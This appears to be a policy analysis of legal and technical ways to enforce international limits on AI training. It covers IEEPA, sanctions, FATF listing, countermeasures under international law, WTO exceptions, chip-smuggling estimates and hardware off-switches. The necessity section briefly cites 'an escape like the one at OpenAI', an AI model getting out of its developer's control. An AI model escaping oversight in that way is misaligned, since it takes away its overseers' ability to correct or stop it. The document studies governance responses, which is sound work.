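The U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (20 February 2026) that IEEPA does not let the president impose tariffs. Trump had relied on his power under the statute to "regulate" imports. The majority held that taxing imports is a separate power, which Congress would have granted expressly had it meant to. It gave blocking imports and prohibiting transactions as examples of what the statute does allow, so an ordinary asset freeze on a foreign developer looks as secure as before.

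The president can no longer use IEEPA to impose a milder penalty, such as a 5 per cent duty on goods from a country that breaks a training limit, raised every month until the country complies. Other statutes allow tariffs, but many require an investigation first or cap the rate and duration.

The ruling also makes it harder to use IEEPA against an American laboratory. Chief Justice Roberts described IEEPA's powers as tools for "sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce". A laboratory training a model in Texas for American customers fits neither description. The argument that a laboratory's foreign investors bring it under IEEPA has some support, because a federal appeals court accepted a similar argument in 2002 when it let the Treasury freeze the assets of the Global Relief Foundation, an Illinois charity. But the threat would still have to come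 substantially from abroad. No earlier president had found a tariff power in IEEPA, and the majority treated this as strong evidence against one. A court could apply the same reasoning to a power to stop domestic research.

An emergency under IEEPA can also last long after its original cause has ended. Roberts pointed out that the first one, which President Carter declared during the Iranian hostage crisis, is still in force. To end an emergency against the president's wishes, Congress would normally need enough votes to override a veto. Because the emergency behind a listing might never end, the listing would need its own release condition.

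### Are published weights information?

IEEPA does not let the president restrict imports or exports of "information or informational materials". Congress created this exemption in 1988. In 1994 it extended the exemption to every "format or medium of transmission" (notes to the U.S. Code, 1996). The statute's current examples include films, photographs and CD-ROMs.

Publicly downloadable model weights could fit that description. The government could reply, as it would in a First Amendment case, that people do not read weights. No court has settled the point, but the TikTok cases favour a broad interpretation. In 2020 two federal judges blocked Trump's attempt to use IEEPA against the Chinese-owned app, partly because its users exchange informational materials. Congress later passed a separate law aimed at TikTok.

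Under the U.S. Code, IEEPA's exemption for information does not protect exports that the government restricts under certain national security controls. This exception covers only exports, so if model weights count as information, the president could not use IEEPA to stop Americans from downloading a Chinese model, even one trained in violation of an agreed limit.

The exemption for informational material would help the developer much less. OFAC has traditionally read it as covering finished works rather than payment for new ones. A Chinese laboratory could argue that the exemption lets Americans download its latest model, but could hardly argue that it covers a contract for 10,000 chips to train the next one.

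### Tornado Cash and software that nobody controls

Tornado Cash is a service that mixes many users' cryptocurrency to hide where it came from. OFAC listed it in August 2022, alleging that it had laundered over $7 billion, including more than $455 million that North Korean hackers had stolen. The listing covered "smart contracts", which are programs that run automatically on a blockchain (a shared record stored on many computers). Tornado Cash's developers, helped by more than a thousand volunteers, had made at least twenty of these programs impossible to change or delete.

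In November 2024, in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, a federal appeals court in New Orleans ruled for six users of the cryptocurrency mixer Tornado Cash who had challenged the sanctions on it. IEEPA lets the president block property, and the judges held that the programs at issue were not property, because nobody can own a program that nobody can change, withdraw or keep others from using. They added that the programs had kept running despite the sanctions, so North Korean hackers could still retrieve their money.

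The decision left room for other listings. It did not cover smart contracts that somebody can still change, as Levin, McDonald and colleagues note in *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer*. The judges did not decide whether OFAC could list Tornado Cash as an organisation. The Treasury stressed both points in a later court filing, according to Paul Hastings' *A Whirlwind of Change*. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the list on 21 March 2025, citing "novel legal and policy issues", according to Steptoe's *Treasury Department Delists Tornado Cash Following the Fifth Circuit's Decision*.

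A model on its developer's own servers is like a smart contract that somebody can still change, because the developer can alter it or switch it off. Published weights are closer to the permanent contracts, since the developer cannot recall the copies. The comparison is imperfect because a developer may keep legal rights through a licence, and the judges distinguished the smart contracts from patents and copyrights, which have owners. The computer that stores a copy also belongs to someone. OFAC could therefore still block a listed company's licence fees, servers and future releases, but it would have much more trouble treating a copy on an unrelated person's laptop in the United States as the company's property.

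Prosecutors can also pursue the people behind the software. In August 2025 a jury convicted Roman Storm, a co-founder of Tornado Cash, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on the sanctions and money-laundering charges. MLex's *Tornado Cash founder's retrial delayed to April 2027* (2026) reports that the judge is still considering Storm's motion for acquittal. Any AI listing would have to come before the developer publishes the weights, because convicting an engineer afterwards does not remove the weights from other people's computers.

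### Pressure on foreign banks

In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas pleaded guilty in the United States to breaking American sanctions and agreed to pay about $8.9 billion. It had moved money through New York for clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba, often hiding their names. New York's regulator also suspended some of its dollar business for a year. The case fell under ordinary sanctions rules rather than secondary sanctions, because the payments passed through American banks, but foreign banks still learned from it how much a sanctioned customer could cost them.

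Secondary sanctions go further because they can apply to payments with no American link. In December 2023 President Biden authorised penalties on foreign banks that handle significant transactions for Russia's military industry. The Treasury can close such a bank's accounts in the United States or freeze its property, even if the bank made the payment in roubles or yuan between two foreign companies. Whether international law allows this is disputed.

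Many Chinese, Turkish and Emirati banks began delaying or refusing Russian payments within weeks. In June 2024 the Treasury widened the order to cover dealings with nearly everyone on its main Russia sanctions list. It first listed a foreign bank under these powers, Keremet Bank of Kyrgyzstan, in January 2025, a year after the threat of listing had begun to change banks' behaviour.

A president could write a similar order for banks that pay for unauthorised training. Banks could recognise a listed developer's name fairly easily, but they would have more trouble applying a FLOP-based criterion, because an invoice for servers does not show what the buyer will run on them. OFAC would first have to name the developers and hidden sites, relying on inspectors or intelligence.

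China could also route the payments through a bank with little to lose from US sanctions. In 2012 the US Treasury cut off the Bank of Kunlun from the US financial system for serving Iranian banks, but it kept handling China's trade with Iran. Blacklisting one of China's largest state banks would put much more pressure on Beijing, but it could set off a financial crisis, so the threat is not very believable. Some governments also have blocking statutes, which forbid their companies to obey foreign sanctions.

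### The Financial Action Task Force

Members of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) put pressure on governments without relying on a treaty. The G7 created it in 1989 to fight money laundering, and it has about forty members. Its forty recommendations cover matters such as how banks should check their customers, and more than 200 countries and territories have promised to follow them. Assessors from other countries examine each country's laws and how well they work in practice.

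FATF can put countries with serious weaknesses on one of two lists. Countries on the "grey list" have agreed to fix their problems under closer monitoring. The "black list" is for the worst cases, such as North Korea and Iran, and FATF asks all countries to apply extra checks or stronger countermeasures to them. Neither list is legally binding in itself, but banks treat listed countries as riskier. Grey-listing reduces money flowing into a country by an estimated average of 7.6 per cent of GDP, according to a 2021 working paper from the International Monetary Fund.

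To get off the grey list, a country must agree to a written action plan and complete it, after which assessors visit to confirm that the changes are real. Pakistan went on the list in 2018, completed 34 tasks under two plans and came off in 2022. These conditions for release are much clearer than any in the American sanctions on AI companies.

FATF is weaker against powerful countries. In 2016 its assessors gave the United States the lowest grade on rules for revealing who owns companies, but FATF never put the country on either of its lists. FATF's members decide by consensus. They suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but did not agree to Ukraine's requests to blacklist it. An AI body with the same rule would have the same consensus problem as the MIRI draft, unless the country under review were excluded from the decision.

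An AI counterpart to financial blacklists would first need a standard that outsiders can check. For example, each country could require operators to register large chip clusters and obtain approval for training runs above a set number of FLOP. Assessors would need to inspect data centres as well as review laws. Chipmakers and cloud companies would take the place of banks, checking their customers and refusing large orders from listed countries. There are far fewer of these companies than banks, so they would be easier to supervise, but the system would depend heavily on the few governments that regulate them.

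The body that lists countries would also have to work much faster than FATF. Years pass between FATF's full assessments of a country, but a hidden cluster could finish a banned run within days or weeks. The body would need monthly reports from chip sellers and data centres, and the power to list a country provisionally if it refused an inspection. The country could come off the list once inspectors had visited the site and confirmed that it was observing the limit.

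## What international law allows without a UN mandate

American law is enough to require a New York bank to freeze a payment on OFAC's orders, but the target's government can still object that the freeze breaks international law. Without an order from the Security Council, a state can justify such a measure by showing that it breaks no international obligation (retorsion), that it responds to an earlier breach by the target (a countermeasure), or that it is the only protection against a grave and imminent danger (necessity).

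The standard text on the last two is the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001). The Commission is a group of legal experts elected by the UN General Assembly. Governments have never turned its articles into a treaty, but courts treat most of them as customary law, which binds states even without a treaty.

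Suppose Brazil has joined a treaty like the MIRI draft. A company in São Paulo starts a training run above the treaty's limit, and the government knows but does nothing. Its inaction breaks the treaty because Brazil promised to prevent such runs, even though it is not responsible for everything its companies do. The Netherlands, another member, wants to respond.

### Retorsion

Retorsion is unfriendly conduct that breaks no international obligation. The International Law Commission gives embargoes, limits on diplomatic contacts and the withdrawal of voluntary aid as examples. The Dutch government could end research cooperation with Brazil or refuse visas to Brazilian engineers. It would not have to prove a breach, give notice or keep its response proportionate, and it could do the same even if Brazil had never joined the treaty.

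Retorsion, which means unfriendly but lawful acts, is the safest legal basis for a club of suppliers, because states have to trade with each other only if they have promised to. Most countries have made such promises, though. North Korea is outside the World Trade Organization (WTO), so the Netherlands can refuse to sell it lithography machines without breaking WTO rules. Refusing to sell them to Brazil, a WTO member, would break those rules unless an exception applied. The law of retorsion also wouldn't require the Netherlands to resume sales once Brazil complied.

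### Countermeasures against a member

A countermeasure lets the Netherlands temporarily break one of its own obligations to Brazil. For example, the Netherlands might suspend an aviation agreement and stop Brazilian airlines from landing in Amsterdam. Under Article 52, it must first call on Brazil to stop the run and repair the damage, and it must also announce its plans and offer to negotiate. Urgent steps, such as a temporary asset freeze, can come before the announcement, because Brazil could otherwise move its money.

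Articles 49 and 53 come close to describing an interlock. A countermeasure must aim to make the offender comply, not to punish it. It must be as reversible as possible and end once the offender has complied. Compliance includes reparation, so the Netherlands could keep its countermeasures in place after the run had finished, for example until Brazil deleted the model's weights. If copies had already spread, Brazil could no longer undo the breach, and the two governments would have to agree on what else would count as compliance.

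Article 51 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility requires a response "commensurate with the injury suffered", which includes the importance of the rights at stake as well as the financial loss. When France refused to let an American airline change to a smaller aircraft in London on its way to Paris, the United States responded by suspending all Air France flights to Los Angeles. Arbitrators accepted this in 1978 because an important principle of aviation policy was involved. But in 1997 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) ruled that Czechoslovakia had gone too far when it diverted the Danube after Hungary abandoned a joint dam project. Cutting off most trade over a training run slightly above the limit would probably be disproportionate, while a secret run at the frontier would justify a much stronger response.

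The Netherlands would also act at its own risk. If the suspicious data centre turned out to be running weather forecasts, the Netherlands would itself be in breach of international law, even if its mistake was honest. The quality of the inspectors' evidence therefore matters legally as well as politically.

Article 50 excludes the use of force, so no state could defend bombing a data centre as a countermeasure. The MIRI draft relies on self-defence instead, which requires an armed attack, and a training run would not normally qualify as one. A countermeasure also can excuse only a breach of duties owed to the offending state. If a company in Singapore had supplied the chips, the Netherlands could not suspend its agreements with Singapore unless Singapore had broken an obligation too.

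### States that the breach does not injure

Only an injured state has a clear right to take countermeasures. Article 48 lets other states demand that a breach stop if the obligation protects a group they belong to or the international community as a whole. Whether they can also take countermeasures is disputed. Article 54 leaves the question open because it preserves their right to take "lawful measures" but does not define the term.

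The Commission found several cases in which states had done so. In 1982 European Community members, Australia, Canada and New Zealand restricted trade with Argentina at Britain's request after it seized the Falkland Islands. In 1986 the United States suspended South African Airways' landing rights because of apartheid, contrary to an aviation agreement. In 1998 Britain banned Yugoslav flights in response to the Kosovo crisis. It first planned to give the year's notice that its agreement required, but then stopped the flights at once, arguing that President Milosevic had forfeited the right to notice on "moral and political grounds".

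These cases were too few, and involved too few states, for the Commission to recognise a right. Supporters of such a right can now also cite the freezing of about $300 billion of Russian central bank reserves after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, mostly by states that Russia had not attacked. They argue that without the right, nobody could enforce a duty owed to everyone when the victim was weak. Opponents reply that it would let powerful states decide for themselves who had broken the law, and most of the governments that have acted this way are Western.

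An AI treaty could avoid much of this dispute. Under Article 42, a breach that radically changes the position of all the other parties counts as an injury to each of them, and a breach of that kind also lets any of them suspend the treaty. A hidden frontier training run would probably qualify, but late registration of a small chip cluster would not. Article 55 lets a treaty replace the general rules with its own, so the drafters could remove the doubt by stating which breaches entitle every member to respond. Such a clause would not help against a country that had never joined.

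### When the country is outside the treaty

If Brazil stayed out, its training run would break no treaty, and the Netherlands would need to find another breach before it could take countermeasures. The best candidate is a breach of the duty to prevent serious cross-border harm, often called the no-harm rule. The tribunal in the *Trail Smelter* arbitration, which ended in 1941, held Canada responsible for smelter fumes that damaged farmland in Washington State. In 1949 the ICJ held Albania responsible for failing to warn British warships of mines in its waters, because a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights.

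The rule requires a state to exercise due diligence, meaning reasonable care given the risk, but not to prevent all harm. If Brazil licensed the run, had the model tested and kept the weights secure, it might meet this standard even if the run exceeded the treaty's limit. Members whose own companies had trained similar models a year earlier would also find it hard to call Brazil's run careless.

Timing is a bigger problem, because under Article 14 a state breaches a duty to prevent an event only when the event occurs. The run might therefore break no rule until the model caused harm abroad. Some related duties apply earlier. In 2015 the ICJ found that Costa Rica had broken international law by building a road along a border river without assessing the risk to Nicaragua, even though Nicaragua had not proved significant harm. By analogy, Brazil could be in breach if it allowed a very large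 run without any risk assessment. But the countermeasures would have to be proportionate to the failure to assess the risk, and Brazil could end them by producing an assessment.

It is also uncertain how far the no-harm rule covers software. The rule developed from cases about physical harm, such as those involving smoke and rivers. Governments disagree about whether a comparable duty binds them in cyberspace, and Britain said in 2021 that there was not yet enough state practice to establish one. The ICJ's 2025 advisory opinion on climate change helps the case for a broader rule, because it said that states must take stringent care to prevent significant harm to the climate and that they owe this duty to all states. But the court could rely on broad scientific agreement about greenhouse gases, and no similar agreement exists about training a large model.

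A state outside the treaty therefore probably does not breach the no-harm rule simply by training a model. The case for a breach would be much stronger if AI agents were attacking foreign computers from Brazilian data centres and the government refused to stop them after a warning.

A state can plead necessity even if no other state has first breached an obligation. Under Article 25, it can set aside an obligation if this is the only way to protect an essential interest against "a grave and imminent peril". The measure must not seriously impair an essential interest of the state to which the acting state owes the obligation, or of the international community. In 1967, after other attempts had failed, Britain bombed the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian tanker aground outside British waters, to burn the oil that threatened the British coast. Britain offered no legal justification, but no government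 protested.

An AI training run is a harder case. The danger must be established objectively, and the state pleading necessity is not the sole judge of it. Scientific uncertainty does not defeat the plea if the evidence available at the time clearly shows the danger. A distant danger can count as imminent if it is certain enough. But few experts would call a catastrophe from a particular run certain, and governments would usually have other options, such as negotiation or better defences.

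A state also cannot plead necessity if it has substantially contributed to the danger, and Hungary lost on this point in the Danube case. The United States and China would face the same objection if their developers had led the race to build such models. A country with no frontier developers would have a better claim but much less to withhold. Even a successful plea lasts only as long as the danger, and the state may have to compensate others for their losses. Necessity might excuse a brief emergency cut-off during an escape like the one at OpenAI, but it is a poor basis for years of export controls.

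### Trade law

Article XI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's main treaty on goods, forbids bans and quotas on exports as well as imports. An export licence that officials can refuse also counts as a restriction. In 2014 the United States, the EU and Japan won a case against China's quotas on rare-earth exports under this rule. A chip embargo on Brazil would break Article XI, and would probably break the GATT's rule against favouring some members over others. Remote access to computing comes under a separate agreement on services, which has security exceptions similar to the GATT's.

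A state could not easily avoid these rules by calling its embargo a countermeasure. The Commission notes that WTO members need authorisation before they suspend trade obligations in response to a breach of WTO rules. In 2006, the WTO's Appellate Body rejected Mexico's argument that its tax on soft drinks made with American sweeteners was justified as a response to a US breach of another treaty. An embargo must therefore fall under an exception in the GATT itself.

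The main exceptions are in Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), reprinted in the Jean Monnet Program's *Security Exceptions* (2025). A member can take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests if the action concerns nuclear materials, concerns arms or other supplies for a military establishment, or is taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". A separate exception covers action under a state's UN Charter obligations to maintain peace. It would protect an embargo the Security Council had ordered under Chapter VII, but probably not one it had only recommended.

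For decades governments disagreed about whether a WTO panel could review a claim of national security. The first panel to decide the question ruled in 2019, after Ukraine complained that Russia was blocking its goods on their way to Central Asia. The panel held that it could decide for itself whether an emergency existed, and it found that the conflict between the two countries was one. It left Russia more freedom to define its security interests. Russia's restrictions only had to meet "a minimum requirement of plausibility" as a way to protect those interests, according to the ruling as quoted in *The Russia – Traffic in Transit Panel Report* (2019). Russia won, which the case note *Russia—Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* describes as unusual for a state defending a WTO case.

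The United States lost when it relied on the same exception. On 9 December 2022, panels ruled for China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey against President Trump's 2018 tariffs on steel and aluminium, finding that a worldwide surplus of metal was not an emergency in international relations. Twelve days later, another panel ruled against an American requirement that goods from Hong Kong carry a "China" label, which the United States had defended by citing Beijing's erosion of the territory's freedoms. The panel accepted that governments were highly concerned, but held that the situation had not reached the "requisite gravity", the South China Morning Post reports.

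These rulings would make it hard to defend a peacetime AI embargo as a response to an emergency. A training run above an agreed FLOP limit is not a war, and governments that were still trading and negotiating normally would struggle to show a crisis in their relations. The exception for military supplies might cover chips bound for an army's data centre, but it fits less well if the worry is that a commercial laboratory will lose control of its model.

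Article XX may suit an interlock better. It allows measures necessary to protect human life or health and does not require an emergency. But the measures must not discriminate unjustifiably between countries where the same conditions exist. A club that denied chips to Brazil while its own members trained equally large models would probably fail this test. Members that kept to the same limit would have a good case, but they would still have to show that the danger was real and that no less restrictive measure would work.

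USTR's *U.S. Oral Opening Statement* (2022) in the Hong Kong case argued that Article XXI is "self-judging", meaning that each member decides for itself what its security requires. On that view, the American chip controls need no further defence, but China could restrict rare earths on the same terms. The USTR (2022) spokesperson rejected the panel's reasoning the day the ruling came out, and Fortune's *WTO tells US goods from Hong Kong are not made in China* (2022) reported that the United States would keep the origin labels.

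### What happens when nobody can hear an appeal

The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear new cases since December 2019, because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges. A losing government can still appeal, which stops the ruling from becoming binding. The United States did this with the steel and Hong Kong decisions in January 2023, so China, Hong Kong and the others could not get the WTO's authorisation to retaliate. If Brazil won a case against an American chip embargo, it could expect the same result.

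The Netherlands would be more exposed to legal challenge than the United States. The EU, China, Brazil, Japan and others have agreed to settle appeals in WTO disputes among themselves by arbitration, but the United States has not joined them. Brazil could therefore obtain a binding ruling against Dutch limits on lithography machines, and the WTO could authorise Brazil to raise tariffs on European goods if the limits stayed in place. As things stand, a supplier club would be most open to legal challenge through its European and Japanese members.

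The club could ask the WTO for a waiver in advance. In 2003 WTO members waived the relevant rules so that countries in the Kimberley Process, a scheme against diamonds that finance wars, could ban diamond trade with countries outside it. A similar waiver would give an AI treaty's ban on supplying non-parties a firm legal basis. A waiver formally needs the support of three-quarters of the members, but in practice they seek consensus, so one determined opponent could probably block it.

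### Rules for foreigners abroad

International law generally lets a state make rules for conduct on its territory and for its own nationals anywhere. A state can also punish foreigners who threaten its vital security from abroad, for instance by forging its currency. Many states claim jurisdiction over crimes against their nationals abroad, and any state can punish a few crimes, such as piracy, no matter who commits them. The United States and the EU also apply their competition laws to foreign conduct with substantial effects at home.

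Secondary sanctions are harder to justify on these grounds. If a Turkish bank lends euros to the laboratory in São Paulo, neither the bank nor the money is American. Critics say that by penalising the loan, the United States dictates policy to Turkey and Brazil. Defenders reply that it is only controlling access to its own banks. That is a strong argument for closing the Turkish bank's account in New York, but a weaker one for fining or prosecuting its managers.

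The danger from AI might justify giving states wider jurisdiction over conduct abroad, since an uncontrolled system in Brazil could harm people everywhere. But the same reasoning would let China prosecute engineers in California.

Extending export controls to goods made abroad raises a similar objection. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline, partly on the grounds that they were using American technology. The European Community protested that goods and technology have no nationality, so they gave Washington no authority over the people holding them abroad. A court in The Hague ordered Sensor, a Dutch company with an American parent, to deliver its equipment despite the American ban. Washington lifted the restrictions that November. The foreign direct product rule now relies on much the same American claim to authority.

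An interlock would need such rules much less if each member restricted its own banks and manufacturers. The Netherlands can restrict ASML under Dutch law, and Turkey can do the same to a Turkish bank under its own law, without either claiming jurisdiction over foreign companies.

### The dispute over unilateral sanctions

Many governments reject sanctions without a UN mandate altogether and call them "unilateral coercive measures". They argue that the Charter gave the power to impose sanctions to the Security Council, and that individual states use economic pressure to force weaker countries to change lawful policies. In 1970 the General Assembly declared that no state may use economic measures to coerce another into giving up the free exercise of its sovereign rights. In a 2016 joint declaration, China and Russia said that states can defeat the purpose of the Council's sanctions by adding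 their own.

They also point to harm to civilians. The Commission cites a UN committee's 1997 warning to distinguish pressure on a country's leaders from suffering inflicted on its most vulnerable people. Refusing to sell frontier chips is much milder than cutting off food or medicine, but closing a country's cloud accounts could disrupt its hospitals. In October 2025, 165 states voted for the General Assembly's annual resolution against the American embargo on Cuba, while seven voted against it and twelve abstained.

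The United States, the EU and Britain answer that Assembly resolutions do not bind states and that a country can stop trading with governments it opposes. In its Nicaragua ruling, the ICJ gave this position some support by declining to treat the American trade embargo as a breach of the customary rule against intervention. They also argue that if only the Council could impose sanctions, its five permanent members and their friends would be safe from them. The EU accepts this argument for its own sanctions but objects when American ones penalise European companies for business outside the United States.

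Whether a sanction is lawful without a UN mandate depends on the kind of measure. If Brazil joined a treaty that provided for a chip ban after a breach, it would have consented to the penalty in advance, and the objection that the ban was unilateral coercion would be much weaker. Consent could not justify a ban on a country that had refused to join. China would probably condemn such a ban as unilateral coercion if it came from an American-led group, although China has restricted its own rare-earth exports without a UN mandate.

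## Leakage, and locks in the hardware

Even a lawful chip ban can leak. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smuggled chips may supply a third of China's AI computing power, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026) by the research institute Epoch AI. Epoch estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought in as much computing capacity as 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An interlock that relied on the same controls would probably leak too, unless the chips themselves limited what smugglers' customers could do with them.

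### Counting smuggled chips

Epoch AI estimated chip smuggling into China in two ways. On the export side, it added up the chips that indictments and news investigations describe as diverted or missing, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered that total for possibly false allegations and raised it for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000. On the Chinese side, it multiplied the number of dealers by the chips each might sell in a year and got 700,000. The published figure combines the two estimates.

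The biggest unknown is what share of smuggling becomes public. Epoch AI assumes between 10 and 80 per cent, with a median of 25, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The total would be about 375,000 if the public cases were 80 per cent of the trade, and 3 million if they were 10 per cent.

The dealer count builds on work by CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank. CNAS found 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Sellers who stated their stock claimed an average of about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per card listing. CNAS called this data patchy and probably unreliable.

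Trade statistics provide a check that does not depend on dealers' claims. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, but this gap is large.

Newer figures are higher and rest on less published evidence. The chip analysis firm SemiAnalysis estimates that over 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware has reached China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause*. The Institute for Progress (IFP), another think tank, assumes that smugglers will take 4 per cent of planned American production in 2026, according to Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026).

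| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000–800,000 |
| Aqib Zakaria, ChinaTalk analyst | To end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000–1.6 million |
| SemiAnalysis | To November 2026 | 1.5 gigawatts of chips | None given |
| IFP (an assumption) | 2026 | 276,000 chips | None given |

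Tom's Hardware divides the 1.5 gigawatts by each chip's rated power to get 1.5 million B200s or 2.1 million H200s. Either number would exceed the top of Epoch's range, although it covers a later period. If the 1.5 gigawatts also includes cooling and the rest of each server, there could be around half as many chips.

Nvidia calls smuggling "a drop in the bucket" and says recent court cases involve less than 0.5 per cent of its controlled products, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. But court cases cover only the smuggling that prosecutors have found and charged. Epoch's median estimate for smuggling is about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power.

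### The court cases

The US Justice Department has brought roughly six cases, according to GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have*. In one of them, the Houston company Hao Global and its founder pleaded guilty in October 2025 to exporting or trying to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s.

The largest case, from March 2026, involves three people linked to the server maker Supermicro. Prosecutors say an intermediary bought about $2.5 billion of servers, but they identify only about $510 million worth as having gone to China, according to Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China*. In October, prosecutors announced the arrest of Greg Lui, accused of helping to send more than $300 million of servers to China. In Taiwan, authorities charged nine people over 130 servers, of which 74, worth about $40 million, allegedly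 reached China.

Together, these four cases involve about $1 billion of hardware. At the price per unit of computing power in the Supermicro case, Epoch's 660,000 H100-equivalents would have cost nearly $12 billion. The cases therefore cover less than a tenth of the estimated trade, and most of the prosecutors' allegations remain unproven.

Customs records alone show even less. C4ADS, an American nonprofit, identified 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million in all. It also found at least 56 restricted chips in the purchasing records of Chinese universities and research institutes. Selling such chips is legal inside China, so buyers there have little reason to hide them from their own government. An agreement that included Beijing could use those records.

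### Computing rented abroad

A Chinese company can also rent banned chips in another country's data centre, which American rules have generally allowed. Epoch's smuggling estimate leaves out these rentals. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* derives a lower limit from news reports of Chinese rentals and an upper limit from chip sales. Some 9 million of the about 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 were available to rent, but the upper limit is very loose because customers anywhere in the world could rent them.

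ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares two estimates of China's total compute. Counting imports, smuggled chips, domestic production and Western cloud services gives 2.7 million H100-equivalents. Working backwards from what Chinese companies do with AI gives 2.8 million, though the article's author admits this involves much guesswork. Epoch's figures imply that about 1.9 million are physically in China. Subtracting that from the 2.7 million suggests that perhaps 800,000 are rented, but this is rough because the studies use different methods.

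Rented chips are a smaller problem for an interlock than smuggled ones. The cloud provider can see how many chips a customer is using at once and can close the account the same day. A supplier club might even prefer outsiders to rent chips rather than buy them. However, the customer could keep any model it had already trained and downloaded.

### Chinese production

Huawei is a weaker alternative to foreign supply than its shipments of 572,000 AI processors in the first half of 2026 suggest. Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, according to the Hudson Institute, which cites an IFP estimate that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300s this year. American companies will make the equivalent of about 6.89 million. Huawei's shipments are consistent with the top of IFP's range. At the same pace, it would ship about 1.1 million processors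 in the year, which would equal about 160,000 B300s if each were a seventh as powerful.

A B300 is equivalent to roughly 2.3 H100s, so even the top of that range is under 400,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch estimates that smugglers brought in 480,000 in 2025 alone. Legal imports could be even larger. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) cites an estimate that the January licensing policy would let Chinese buyers purchase almost a million H200s, more than twice China's expected output of comparable chips.

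For now, then, China's supply depends more on foreign sellers and smugglers than on its own factories. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* adds that domestic chips tend to have many defects and to be split among several developers, which makes a very large training run harder.

### What the leaked chips could train

An H100 running at 40 per cent of its top speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP) a second. At that rate, 140,000 H100s, the CNAS figure for 2024, would perform about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. Epoch's 660,000 would perform 2.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, with a range of 1.0 to 5.5 × 10²⁷.

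William Fithian, a Berkeley statistician who co-wrote the hardwired-pause paper, told Nautilus that OpenAI probably trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. If it used 100,000 Blackwell chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, a five-month run would take about 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The leaked chips could do that much computation in under two months if one developer had them all in one place.

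But the smuggled chips are spread among many buyers. One dealer told the New York Times in 2024 that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. Chips in different cities cannot exchange updates to a model's weights fast enough for ordinary training, and in a mixed cluster the fast chips sit idle until the slow ones finish. Buyers also use many of their chips to run existing models. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* cites a Bloomberg report of plans for 115,000 restricted processors in western China, spread over dozens of data centres.

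How much leakage matters depends on where the compute limit is set. A single order of 300 H100s would perform 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days, enough to reach the ban threshold in the MIRI draft but only about a thousandth of the compute in an Astra-sized run. The $510 million of servers in the Supermicro indictment could perform about 10²⁶ FLOP if they were all in one cluster. Leakage on the present scale would therefore defeat a low cap, but someone would have to combine many separate purchases to threaten a cap near the frontier.

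### Location reporting

Engineers have proposed several ways to keep some control over a chip after its sale. The mildest would show where the chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the server sending its message, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. An inspector could narrow down the location further by using several servers.

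The system needs secure keys, a network of servers and owners who keep their chips connected. If a chip fails to reply, that raises suspicion but doesn't reveal where the chip is. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia has confirmed it is working on a location tool but had not released it by October 2026. That month the Israeli security company Lava said it had found 32 banned B300 chips on the network of China Telecom, a state-owned operator, but could not tell where they physically were.

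Congress may make such tools compulsory through the Chip Security Act, one of the bills it may add to the annual defence act. The version that AI Central dates to March 2026 proposed building tracking technology into chips. The bill would help enforce export controls, but it would not stop anyone from training a model.

Location reports could also expose secret military sites, and a list of data-centre coordinates would help anyone planning to bomb the data centres. China is already suspicious of American chips. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the H20 chip. Nvidia denied the allegation.

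### Licences that expire

A chip could also require a digital licence to keep working. The manufacturer or a regulator would sign the licence for a set period or amount of use, and the chip would check the signature and stop when the licence ran out. This is the closest hardware equivalent to a breath-alcohol lock.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building thousands of small security blocks into each chip. Each block would check the licence separately and stop essential operations without it, so defeating one would not unlock the chip. An earlier proposal by the same authors would use firmware, the software built into the chip, and the security hardware that existing chips already have. That would be quicker to introduce but easier for an expert with physical access to break. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) deals with slowing a chip's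 AI work instead of stopping it.

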